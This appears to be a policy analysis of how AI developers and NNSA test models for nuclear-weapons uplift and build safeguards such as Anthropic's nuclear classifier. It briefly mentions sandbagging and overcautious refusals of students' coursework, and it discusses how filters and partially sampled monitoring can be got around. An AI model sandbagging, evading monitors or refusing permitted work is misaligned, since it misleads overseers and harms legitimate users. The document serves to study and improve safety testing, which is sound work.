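A low score is only informative if the testers tried hard to get a high one. They should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, give it the tools that real users will have, and allow several attempts. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Testers can easily check the set-up by running it on an equally hard neighbouring subject, such as medical physics. If the model does badly there too, despite good results elsewhere, the set-up is probably at fault.

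If a model still fails basic reactor physics after the testers have done all this, that is fairly strong evidence that it can't help much with a weapon. This kind of evidence is disappearing as models improve. They were already getting about three-quarters of OpenAI's questions right in early 2025, and today's models are much stronger. Once a model passes the unclassified tests, testers can no longer use them to rule out that it could help with a weapon.

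A high score doesn't establish uplift either, unless the testers know how people do without the model. OpenAI published expert scores for several of its biology tests (on one, a group of experts working to a consensus scored 80%), but none for the two nuclear sets. Without that baseline, a score of 74% could be better or much worse than what a nuclear engineer with internet access would get.

Scores can also be too high because the model has seen the answers. For example, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* reports that the model solved 56.8% of university-level hacking puzzles with web access, but its score fell to 39% when OpenAI excluded attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online. OpenAI considers its nuclear scores free of this problem because it never published the questions. Keeping them private also avoids giving attackers a list of important topics, but it prevents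 outsiders from checking the questions or the answers.

The answer key is the hardest problem to fix. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and its answer key comes from open literature that is wrong on the 10 most sensitive ones. A model that repeats the literature scores 100%, while a model that has worked out the truth on those 10 scores 90%. The more dangerous model gets the lower score, and a developer without clearances would attribute the difference to ordinary mistakes. Adding more questions or better open sources doesn't solve this, because only someone with access to the secret answers can spot the error.

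The wording of a conclusion should reflect these limits. Suppose that a developer has run such a test on a new model and has also tested nuclear engineers. With invented numbers, a justified conclusion would be:

> With refusals switched off and access to the web, the model correctly answered 74% of 87 unpublished questions on radiological and nuclear subjects. Nuclear engineers using a search engine got 76% right. The answer key came from open sources, and nobody with access to Restricted Data checked it. We found no sign of uplift on these questions. We did not test whether the model could help someone build a nuclear device, so we draw no conclusion about that.

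An unjustified conclusion from the same results would be:

> Our evaluations found no nuclear uplift, so the model does not increase the risk of nuclear terrorism.

This uses a null result on unclassified questions to make a claim about steps the developer couldn't test. It would be just as wrong to conclude from a model's 74% score on a nuclear test that it can help terrorists build a bomb.

OpenAI's conclusion that o1 "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing such weapons falls somewhere in between. OpenAI noted the limits of its tests, but "cannot" is still too strong because the tests left out some of the steps. "We found no evidence that it can" would have fitted the results better.

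## Arrange testing with cleared government experts

Most people in the United States who can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct work for NNSA or the national laboratories. A developer therefore has to persuade the government to run the test, then hand over a model and accept a short summary of the testers' findings.

### Who may test, and on what authority

In October 2024 the White House issued President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which gave unusually detailed public instructions for this work. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead voluntary unclassified testing for most risks, but the Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk. NNSA had 120 days to develop a way of testing models quickly for nuclear and radiological risk. Biden wanted it to have:

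- computers that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests using Restricted Data and secret information about threats;
- automated tests that staff would update regularly, and an interface through which experts could question a model themselves;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely, including companies' private models and models that anyone can download.

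NNSA was to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It would test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that might make the model better at the task). At least once a year, the department had to tell the President what it had found, whether anything needed fixing, and whether its test methods were good enough.

President Trump replaced these instructions on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and its public text assigns no agency to test models for nuclear or radiological risk. A classified annex, which was due by early September, may assign that task. NSPM-11 leaves agencies' legal powers intact, so NNSA can probably continue testing without a new instruction, but NNSA no longer has a public deadline or a public duty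 to report to the President.

The administration complained of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This explanation had little to do with nuclear testing.

Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that did create a classified testing process, but only for cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or mention nuclear risk. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June directives as a more cautious approach to AI. That may be right for cybersecurity, but the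 public instructions now contain less on nuclear risk than they did in 2024.

Developers still usually arrange this testing through agreements with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI and the companies had renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the administration asked CAISI to lead testing for national security risks, together with agencies that have the relevant expertise. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

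Experts from other agencies can join the testing through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its founding members in November 2024 included the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its remit included radiological and nuclear security. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies.

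| Basis | What it offers for nuclear testing | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | A detailed task for NNSA, with deadlines and yearly reports | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Joint tests by several agencies, with nuclear risk in scope | Active in May 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A general role for CAISI, with help from expert agencies | CAISI's agreements reflect it |
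| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary tests, in classified settings if needed | The newest date from May 2026 |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Nothing on nuclear risk | In force for cyber capabilities |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | No task in the public text | In force, with a classified annex |

A developer that has signed an agreement with CAISI shouldn't assume that anyone will test its model for nuclear risk. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the administration has not disclosed the agreements' details, and CAISI's stated focus does not include nuclear risk. The developer should ask for NNSA by name and find out what authority NNSA is now working under.

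Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both institutes repeated access to its models and filters. But the testers were trying to get past the filters, which they could do without knowing whether an answer about weapons was true. The Atomic Weapons Establishment holds most of Britain's nuclear weapons knowledge, and a public British equivalent of NNSA's AI testing is hard to find. The US and Britain exchange some nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement, so they could in principle check each other's judgements, but a company can't count on this.

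### How Anthropic and NNSA did it

The best-documented example began in April 2024, six months before NSM-25. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA started by red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The pilot ran through February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June 2024. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. In August 2025 Anthropic said the evaluations were continuing.

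Work of this kind starts with an agreement, which lawyers can write without using any secrets. Since testing is voluntary, the agreement may be the only thing that obliges the government to tell the company anything. It should settle at least:

- which versions of the model the government will receive, and when it will delete them;
- whether the government may use them for anything except testing;
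- how soon the testers will report, and in what form;
- whether the company may say publicly that a test took place, and who approves the wording.

Trump's executive order required protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk when developers give the government early access to models for cyber purposes. An agreement to test models for nuclear risks could include the same protections.

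Next, the model has to run in a classified setting, because the testers' questions may be secret and typing them into a public chatbot would send them to the company's computers. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. In an arrangement like this, a copy of the model runs inside the classified system, and the questions and answers stay there. Engineers without clearances can't read the logs, even to fix a fault, so the company should first use harmless questions to check that the model performs as well inside the classified system as it does outside.

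The government's computing facilities have improved since the pilot. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, also built with Amazon, that is the first with enterprise authorisation for Restricted Data classified as Secret. NNSA intends to use it for product development, simulation and data analysis across its sites, and did not mention testing AI models for risk. But a cloud that can hold Restricted Data could make such tests much easier to repeat.

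Cleared experts then question the model. They can follow up on a partly correct answer, though automated questions cover more ground. An expert who knows the answer may unintentionally give it away, as the supervisors of the Nth Country Experiment recognised, and so overestimate how much the model would help someone who doesn't know it. To avoid this, one group could question the model without knowing the secret answers, and another could grade the transcripts. Both groups would have to work inside the classified setting, because the model might produce sensitive information.

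The graders record their findings in a classified report. For each worrying answer, they should note how much it adds to what the same kind of person could find elsewhere, and which stage of the threat model it would help with.

Finally, officials decide what the testers may tell the company. A general verdict is much easier to release than a score for each question. If the testers choose one of three verdicts (no concern, more testing needed, or stronger protections needed), the company learns at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Marking each of 100 answers right or wrong could reveal up to 100 bits, some of which might confirm secrets. Each additional verdict can reveal more, so the agreement should also set the number of rounds.

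Anthropic disclosed its partner, the models, the start date, the classification level and the length of the pilot, but not the findings. It told Axios that it planned to share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Any detailed nuclear findings could presumably go only to people with clearances.

### Which model to test, and how often

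Government experts should start with a version of the model that has no refusals or filters. If they find nothing worrying in it, they can skip the protected version, which saves scarce expert time. If they do find something, they can then test whether the protections keep it from users. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic provided the two institutes with versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with a description of its safeguards and the scores its filters gave each attempt. It is not publicly clear which versions NNSA tested in the pilot, so outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring finding would have reflected gaps in Claude's knowledge or its refusals.

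Tools are harder to reproduce on a classified system because it has no connection to the public internet. Many users now run models that search the web, write code and work on a task for hours, so a model that answers from memory inside the system may be less capable than the same model outside. Testers can load a large library of open papers for the model to search. They should also give it coding tools and enough time and computing power to use them.

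The tested model should be close to the one people will use. NNSA was still testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet months after its release, which was reasonable for a pilot but too late to inform the decision to release it. NSM-25's 30-day limit for a first evaluation would have fit fairly well into the weeks between the end of training and release. That limit is no longer in force, so a developer has to negotiate one.

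Having experts spend months testing every update would be impractical. The developer can instead run the automated questions on each new model and bring back the human testers when scores rise noticeably, when it adds an important tool, or when a new method of getting round refusals appears. It should also schedule some human testing regardless of the scores, because an automated test can't reveal a danger that nobody wrote a question about.

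Working repeatedly with the same testers also helps. Anthropic reports that sustained collaboration helped the institutes find more complex weaknesses than single evaluations would have. In one case they found a way around the filters that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. But long-standing testers may share the same blind spots, so NNSA should occasionally bring in experts from a different laboratory.

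### Who at the company should hold a clearance

Employees need an agency to sponsor them for a clearance, and they normally have to be US citizens who need access to classified information for a particular job. The company needs separate approval to hold classified information on site, which involves a review of any foreign owners. NSPM-11 directs agencies to develop partnerships with AI companies that may include help with vetting staff, though the partnerships are meant to protect AI technology from theft and other threats.

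I would seek clearances for very few people. One should understand how the company trains and tests its models, so that the government experts can ask that person why a model behaved as it did. Another should have the authority to delay a release. An uncleared chief executive would have to trust the advice of a safety researcher who can't explain the classified report behind it. A cleared manager could read the report, but still couldn't explain it to uncleared colleagues.

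Clearances also make the company's other work harder, because employees who hold them must then follow the "no comment" rule. The person who writes the company's unclassified nuclear questions should probably remain uncleared.

### What a null result means when the evidence is secret

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to NNSA's tests for the same reason she objects to Anthropic's classifier. If Claude had never seen sensitive nuclear data, a test that finds nothing may show only that Claude lacked the data, and wouldn't show that the testers had asked the right questions.

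She is right about the test, but a null result can still be useful evidence about the model. If Claude 3 Sonnet couldn't help with a weapon because it lacked the necessary knowledge, users couldn't get that help from it either. A lack of secret documents also doesn't show that a model can't help, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a weapon without them. Testers want to know whether a model can do the same, and later models are more likely to be able to.

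How reassuring a null result should be depends on how likely the test was to find a danger if there was one. Suppose that before the test there is a chance $c$ that the model has a dangerous ability, and that the test would detect it with probability $d$. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has the ability despite a null result is

$$\frac{c(1-d)}{1-cd}$$

With invented values of $c = 0.2$ and $d = 0.9$, a null result reduces the chance from 20% to about 2%. With $d = 0.3$, the chance only falls to about 15%. A company that is told "no concern" can't know which case applies unless the testers also tell it something about $d$.

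NNSA could answer much of Khlaaf's objection by estimating $d$. Inside the classified setting, staff could fine-tune one copy of a model on a small amount of sensitive material and give it to testers who don't know which copy they have. If the testers miss the altered copy, a null result on the ordinary one means little. NSM-25 already provided for tests on fine-tuned models, though as a way to bring out a model's full ability. The altered copy might itself count as Restricted Data, so it could never leave the classified setting, and NNSA would have to guard or destroy it. The check would also be imperfect, because a model that remembers a secret behaves differently from one that works it out. But a rough estimate of $d$ would be better than none, and NNSA could probably release it without revealing any test questions.

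Anthropic has told its critics that its safety work is meant to prepare for future models. This is a good reason to start early, since clearances, agreements and classified computers take a long time to arrange. But preparing for future models makes the quality of the test more important, because testers who practise on models with too little knowledge to be dangerous won't naturally find out whether their methods would catch a dangerous one.

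Another problem, raised by Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, is that when the evidence is secret, the public has to put a lot of trust in judgements made in private. An assurance from NNSA is more credible than one from the company alone, because NNSA has the relevant knowledge and doesn't profit directly from sales of the model. But experts can make mistakes, and secrecy keeps most of the people who might notice them from seeing the evidence.

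Publishing more can't fully solve this problem, but cleared people outside the programme can check some of the work. A second national laboratory could grade a sample of the transcripts without seeing the first laboratory's grades. The Government Accountability Office could examine the methods and publish an unclassified verdict on whether they were adequate, much as it published the outcome of its chatbot test but withheld the prompts. NNSA and the developer could also release details unrelated to weapon design, including the model version, the hours of testing and whether the testers had working tools. An outside check matters more now that the department no longer has to tell the President each year whether its methods are adequate, as NSM-25 required.

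### Companies with secrets, and testers who buy from them

Sensitive government information can be stolen from any company that receives it. AI companies are attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, and their staff routinely share documents and store conversations for later training. If a secret prompt ended up in training data, a future model might learn it. The simplest protection is for the company to receive as little sensitive information as possible. Testers can keep their questions and transcripts within government, give the company a verdict and, where necessary, provide less sensitive guidance for building filters.

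The government also takes on a risk, because it holds a copy of the model with its protections removed. Anyone who stole that copy wouldn't need to get past any refusals. NNSA has long experience guarding secrets, but the agreement should still specify who may access the copy and require proof that it has been deleted.

Another difficulty is that the Department of Energy is both a tester and a customer. In July 2025, while the NNSA work was still under way, the Livermore laboratory made Claude available to its roughly 10,000 staff, including for research on nuclear deterrence (Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* calls it one of the largest such deployments in the laboratory system). Anthropic later announced a multi-year partnership with the department under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, that could affect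 the work of all 17 national laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the NNSA work as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments, which sounds as much like preparing to buy Claude as testing it for danger.

None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and a department that uses a model every day may be better at testing it. But a laboratory that has built its work around Claude has reason to hope the tests go well, and a company that wants contracts has reason not to press for an awkward retest. A laboratory's roles as user and tester can also conflict, since a weapons laboratory may value nuclear knowledge that would be worrying in a public chatbot.

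It helps if the people who test models are not the people who buy them. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke to Axios about the pilot in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. An office like hers is the right kind to lead the tests, as long as its staff can report a bad result without going through the people who manage the contracts. Amazon also hosts classified clouds while investing in Anthropic and developing its own Nova models, so a competing developer might reasonably ask for another host.

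### The 2026 dispute and what it did to testing

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, called unprecedented.

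The order applied to NNSA. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Agencies had six months, until around the end of August, to phase out the products. The result of the review does not appear to be public, so it is unknown whether NNSA stopped testing Claude, continued, or paused and resumed.

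Testing could have survived, because NSPM-11 distinguishes between examining a model for danger and relying on it for work. It tells agencies to end certain contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, but it allows waivers of up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the possible grounds. Other security work with Anthropic did continue. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, a US official told the Associated Press in June that intelligence agencies had worked with the company, using its Mythos model, to look for weaknesses in classified government systems.

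Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further than a ban on government use, announcing that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had applied this fully to Amazon, which hosted Anthropic's classified tests, Anthropic might have lost that host even if NNSA had wanted to continue.

A later episode showed that passing a government test doesn't protect a company from other parts of the government. On 12 June officials ordered Anthropic to withdraw its new Fable and Mythos models, citing a national security threat. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cites an unnamed source who said the company had completed the government's pre-release testing and had approval to release Fable. The administration then barred foreign nationals from using the models, so Anthropic disabled them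 for every customer. Mythos had raised concerns about hacking, and there is no sign that nuclear risk played a part.

Developers should avoid depending on a single political relationship. A testing agreement should be separate from any sales contract, so that cancelling one doesn't cancel the other. It should also specify what happens to unfinished tests and let the developer keep any releasable findings it already has. If the government stops testing, the developer should report that its last classified result applies to an older model, and shouldn't apply that result to a new one.

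Other companies have some of the arrangements needed for this testing. Besides the three companies in CAISI's May announcement, OpenAI signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, as Anthropic did. OpenAI also agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network in 2026. This could help with clearances and secure computers, but it doesn't provide testing by nuclear experts. It is hard to find a public account of nuclear red-teaming as specific as Anthropic's for any other developer. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offers the company's approach, through the Frontier Model Forum, as a blueprint for others who want to work with NNSA.

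### Open-weight and foreign developers

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so NNSA can test one without the developer's permission. This lets it check models from companies that refuse to cooperate or are based in rival countries. But a test after release comes too late to prevent misuse. An American company planning an open release therefore has a stronger reason than other developers to approach NNSA early and wait for the results.

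The test also has to be harsher, covering only the model without safeguards and versions fine-tuned on whatever nuclear literature users could find. If the experts report a concern, filters on the company's own service won't solve it. The company could train a version with less nuclear knowledge and have it retested, or keep the weights private.

Developers outside the United States have fewer options. They can't expect to see classified American findings, although the US government could choose to give them a general verdict. A company in Britain, France or another nuclear-armed state can ask its own government, which has people who know the answers. The company would need to find out whether that government has a secure place to run the model, and the government's verdict may be just as hard for outsiders to check.

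A developer in a country without nuclear weapons may have nobody there who can grade answers about weapon design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping other states make these weapons, so they have good reason to be careful about sending graders or detailed results. The developer can work with its national nuclear regulator, which has expertise in radioactive sources and facility security, on those two areas. For nuclear devices, the developer can offer the model to a nuclear-armed government for testing and ask for only a one-line verdict.

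## Build and check safeguards without seeing the secrets

If cleared experts find that a model gives worrying answers, the developer has to keep those answers from users, usually without learning exactly what was wrong with them. The best public example of such a safeguard is a classifier that Anthropic and NNSA announced in August 2025, an AI system that labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign.

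### How Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier

NNSA couldn't share classified information with Anthropic, which in turn had to keep its users' conversations private. Anthropic says working around these limits was harder than the technical work.

After a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and the staff used it to build the classifier.

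They then needed test conversations with known labels. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. This avoided using real conversations, which would have exposed users, or secret test questions, which would have exposed what NNSA knows. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback, and the two repeated the cycle.

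The method works because a classifier can detect a worrying question without access to the answer. An expert who labels a question "concerning" also reveals much less than one who marks an answer correct. The labels still show which topics worry NNSA, so a developer should keep the prompts secure and never show users the classifier's scores.

The classifier probably has a blind spot, though, because NNSA could share only indicators that were safe to reveal. The list may therefore omit topics that are too sensitive even to name. The synthetic prompts wouldn't reveal this gap, because they also came from examples that NNSA could share. NNSA could check for it by running a copy of the classifier on secret prompts in a classified setting, then telling the developer only whether it caught more than, say, nine in ten. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test.

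NNSA's indicators and the published test results also cover only nuclear weapons, so the results are not evidence about radiological devices, where Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, or about sabotage of nuclear plants. A developer can build much of a radiological classifier without NNSA because most of the science is public.

### What the test results imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The number of benign prompts doesn't appear to be public, but readers can estimate it from these figures.

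Every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If $q$ is the share of prompts that were concerning, the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% of $q$:

$$q = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

With 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 81 were benign.

So the claim of zero false positives is based on about 80 prompts. If something never happens in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (a 95% bound known as the rule of three). Here that is $3/81$, or about 3.7%. This calculation uses rounded figures, and the bound would be somewhat lower if the test had many more than 300 prompts. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%.

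The 96.2% figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% if half the prompts were concerning. On real traffic, where nearly every conversation is harmless, a program that labelled everything benign would be more than 99.9% accurate without detecting a single threat. Missed threats and false alarms are also easy to confuse. Axios had to correct its story after reporting the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the tool had wrongly flagged.

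The choice of prompts is a bigger concern than their number. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples, while real conversations are often ambiguous. A synthetic test is also weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch someone who deliberately words questions to avoid detection. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused the prompts it had refined the classifier on, the figures probably overstate how well the classifier works.

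Anthropic got some better evidence by accident when its own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any. Still, other developers should copy the method by regularly putting known test conversations into live traffic and counting how many the classifier catches. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would work less well, because real attempts are so rare that the sample would almost never contain one.

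### Why a flag needs a second review

Suppose that 10 out of 10 million conversations are concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. At the published detection rate, it would correctly flag 9 or 10 conversations:

$$10 \times 0.948 \approx 9.5$$

It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones:

$$9{,}999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000$$

Only about one flag in a thousand would be real. At a false positive rate of 3.7%, there would be about 370,000 false flags.

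These numbers may be too pessimistic, because the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, and the classifier is much less likely to flag a request for a recipe. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject and the classifier never flags the others, a 0.1% rate gives about 10 false flags, and 3.7% gives about 370. A small team could read 370 conversations but not 370,000. Developers therefore need to measure the rate on real traffic, but Anthropic hasn't published that rate. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false flags, which a large company can easily collect.

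In either case, a flag alone shouldn't lead to a ban. A second stage can look at each flagged conversation more carefully, since it has far fewer to process. If it kept 95% of the true flags and cleared 99% of the 10,000 false ones, about 9 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, few enough that analysts could read them all.

Anthropic soon found that it needed a second stage. News from the Middle East led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June. A second tool, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. A question about enriched uranium that may look suspicious on its own looks like interest in the news when a hundred people ask similar questions on the day of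 an airstrike.

False flags therefore tend to come in bursts, and a team large enough for an average week may be too small during a crisis. Grouping conversations is also risky because a real attempt could go unmentioned in a summary of a hundred harmless ones. A developer can test for this by adding a conversation already known to be concerning to the group.

People make the final judgement. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), a job advertisement from July, describes analysts who read real conversations and decide whether each is "benign research or a credible attempt at harm". Applicants need a relevant degree or professional experience, and experience enforcing policies on a large platform. The post was one of 32 openings at the company for preventing misuse, from explosives to nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

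The advertisement doesn't require a security clearance. That seems workable, because the analyst has to judge what the user is trying to do, and can often do so without knowing whether Claude's answer was correct. An analyst who comes across a technical claim that could be Restricted Data should stop and follow the company's procedure. Automatic summaries should describe what the user asked for without repeating technical details, which would create more copies of the claim. Anthropic also says it sponsors visas, so it would have to consider the Part 810 export rule before a foreign analyst read conversations about controlled technology.

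None of these stages helps with conversations that the classifier doesn't check. At launch it monitored only "a percentage of Claude traffic", and Anthropic didn't say how much. If it checked a random 10% of conversations, it would catch a single concerning one about 9.5% of the time, but would catch at least one of 20 from the same person about 86% of the time. Partial monitoring is reasonable for an experiment and fairly good against persistent users, but it is poor protection against someone who needs only one answer.

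### How the other safeguards compare

A developer has several other ways to limit misuse, and they differ in how much it needs to know about the secrets.

| Safeguard | If the developer doesn't know which facts are sensitive | If anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Catches requests that match the indicators, and may miss topics that the indicators leave out | Users can run the model without it |
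| Training to refuse | Can refuse whole topics or requests with a harmful purpose | Lasts until someone trains it away |
| Filtering training data | Has to remove whole subjects, including useful ones | Lasts until someone adds the knowledge back |
| Limiting access | Still works, because it depends on who the user is | Stops working |
| Account review | Still works, because it depends on what the user does | Stops working |

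Training a model to refuse is the natural first safeguard. The developer can write examples of obviously harmful requests without knowing any secrets, and the model learns to refuse similar ones. This training works less well when users hide their purpose or ask in an unusual form. OpenAI's o1 refused the most worrying prompts in its conversations with experts but answered multiple-choice questions on the same subjects.

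Filtering training data seems more thorough, because it keeps the knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that filtering shows promise but that its effectiveness is still an open research question. It also notes that it can be hard to identify specific nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own.

Secrecy makes precise filtering harder still. A precise filter would need a list much like the reading list that the government still redacts from the report on the Nth Country Experiment. Cleared staff could run the filter for the developer, but the developer could easily identify the removed documents by comparing the data before and after. To hide which documents were sensitive, the staff would also have to remove many harmless ones.

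A developer acting alone can filter only by broad topic. The areas that Part 1045 lists as presumed classified are a reasonable starting point, but filtering them out would also remove much legitimate history and physics. A capable model might still work out the missing facts from what remained, or find them on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the company cleaned and filtered its training data with methods that included classification, but it doesn't specify whether the company removed nuclear material.

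The developer can limit access without knowing anything about weapons. For example, Anthropic released a new model in June 2026 as two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of its capabilities. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, when Fable detects cybersecurity questions, it passes them to a less capable model. A developer could similarly send flagged nuclear questions to an older model that cleared experts had tested without finding a concern. Students would still get an answer, and the developer wouldn't have to decide which new facts were dangerous.

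Account review means examining a user's behaviour over time. An analyst might notice that someone keeps rephrasing a refused question, or asks about concealment as well as physics. Review also helps against people who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, as long as they use one account. But it is slow, and a ban can't take back an answer the user has already received. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, but this figure covers all violations and doesn't show how many involved nuclear weapons.

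These measures work best together. Anthropic describes one set of protections in which fast classifiers block harmful use as it happens, and more powerful ones later look for attempts to get around them. Blocking matters if one answer could do serious harm, because an analyst who reads a flag the next morning is too late to prevent it. But blocking also means that every false positive stops a harmless answer. A developer could set a high threshold for blocking and a lower one for review, so that doubtful conversations continue while someone checks them.

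An open-weight developer can rely very little on these safeguards. Its classifier, access limits and account reviews protect only the service it runs itself. Refusals and the effects of data filtering remain in downloaded copies, but users can remove refusals with further training, and can weaken filtering by training the model on public documents or giving it a search tool. Filtering probably takes more work to undo, because the user has to find the right documents, which gives some protection against novices but much less against a state programme.

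### The cost to legitimate users

False flags fall mainly on the small number of people who discuss nuclear subjects often. Suppose a nuclear engineering student has 100 such conversations a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would be about 10%. In practice the flags would probably cluster, because a student whose thesis resembles an indicator could trigger one every week. If each flag led to a refusal or a suspended account, that student would get little use from the model.

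Different professions would lose different things:

- Students need explanations of fission, reactors and enrichment that also appear in their textbooks. Anthropic itself gives refused coursework as an example of an overcautious system.
- Reactor engineers work with nuclear fuel, shielding and accident scenarios. A filter may mistake a question about how a safety system could fail for a plan to sabotage it.
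- Doctors use radioactive sources to treat cancer and may have to treat contaminated patients. A refusal could delay care in an emergency.
- Arms control researchers have to discuss weapons and how states might build them in secret, so the subject of a conversation can't separate their work from misuse.

The arms control researchers are probably the hardest group to protect. The false flags during news about the Middle East suggest that a classifier makes more mistakes in a crisis, which is when governments and journalists most need these researchers' help. Filtering training data could do them more lasting harm, because a model trained without material on enrichment can't help someone assess a country's enrichment programme.

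Mishcon de Reya tested Fable on cybersecurity work and found that its broad safeguards interrupted legitimate security professionals during routine tasks that would not have helped an attacker. The firm also notes that Anthropic keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to detect misuse, which may deter people who care about privacy. Nuclear safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, but comparable tests with nuclear professionals are hard to find, and the roughly 80 benign prompts in Anthropic's test are too few to show whether they do.

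Developers can exempt trusted users, as Anthropic does for some users of its other classifiers. Staff at a national laboratory who study nuclear deterrence are obvious candidates. But a university address or a job in the industry isn't proof of good intentions, as A. Q. Khan's time at Urenco shows. An exemption should cover only the subjects a person works on, and the developer should still monitor the account in case someone steals it. People without an employer to vouch for them, such as independent researchers and students in poorer countries, would still have legitimate requests blocked more often.

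The easiest improvement is to ask these groups for difficult but harmless questions and add them to the benign half of the test. Fifty questions each from students, reactor engineers, hospital physicists and arms control researchers would give 200. Calculating a false positive rate for each group would show whose questions were wrongly flagged most often, which a single average would hide.

### Adoption and later results

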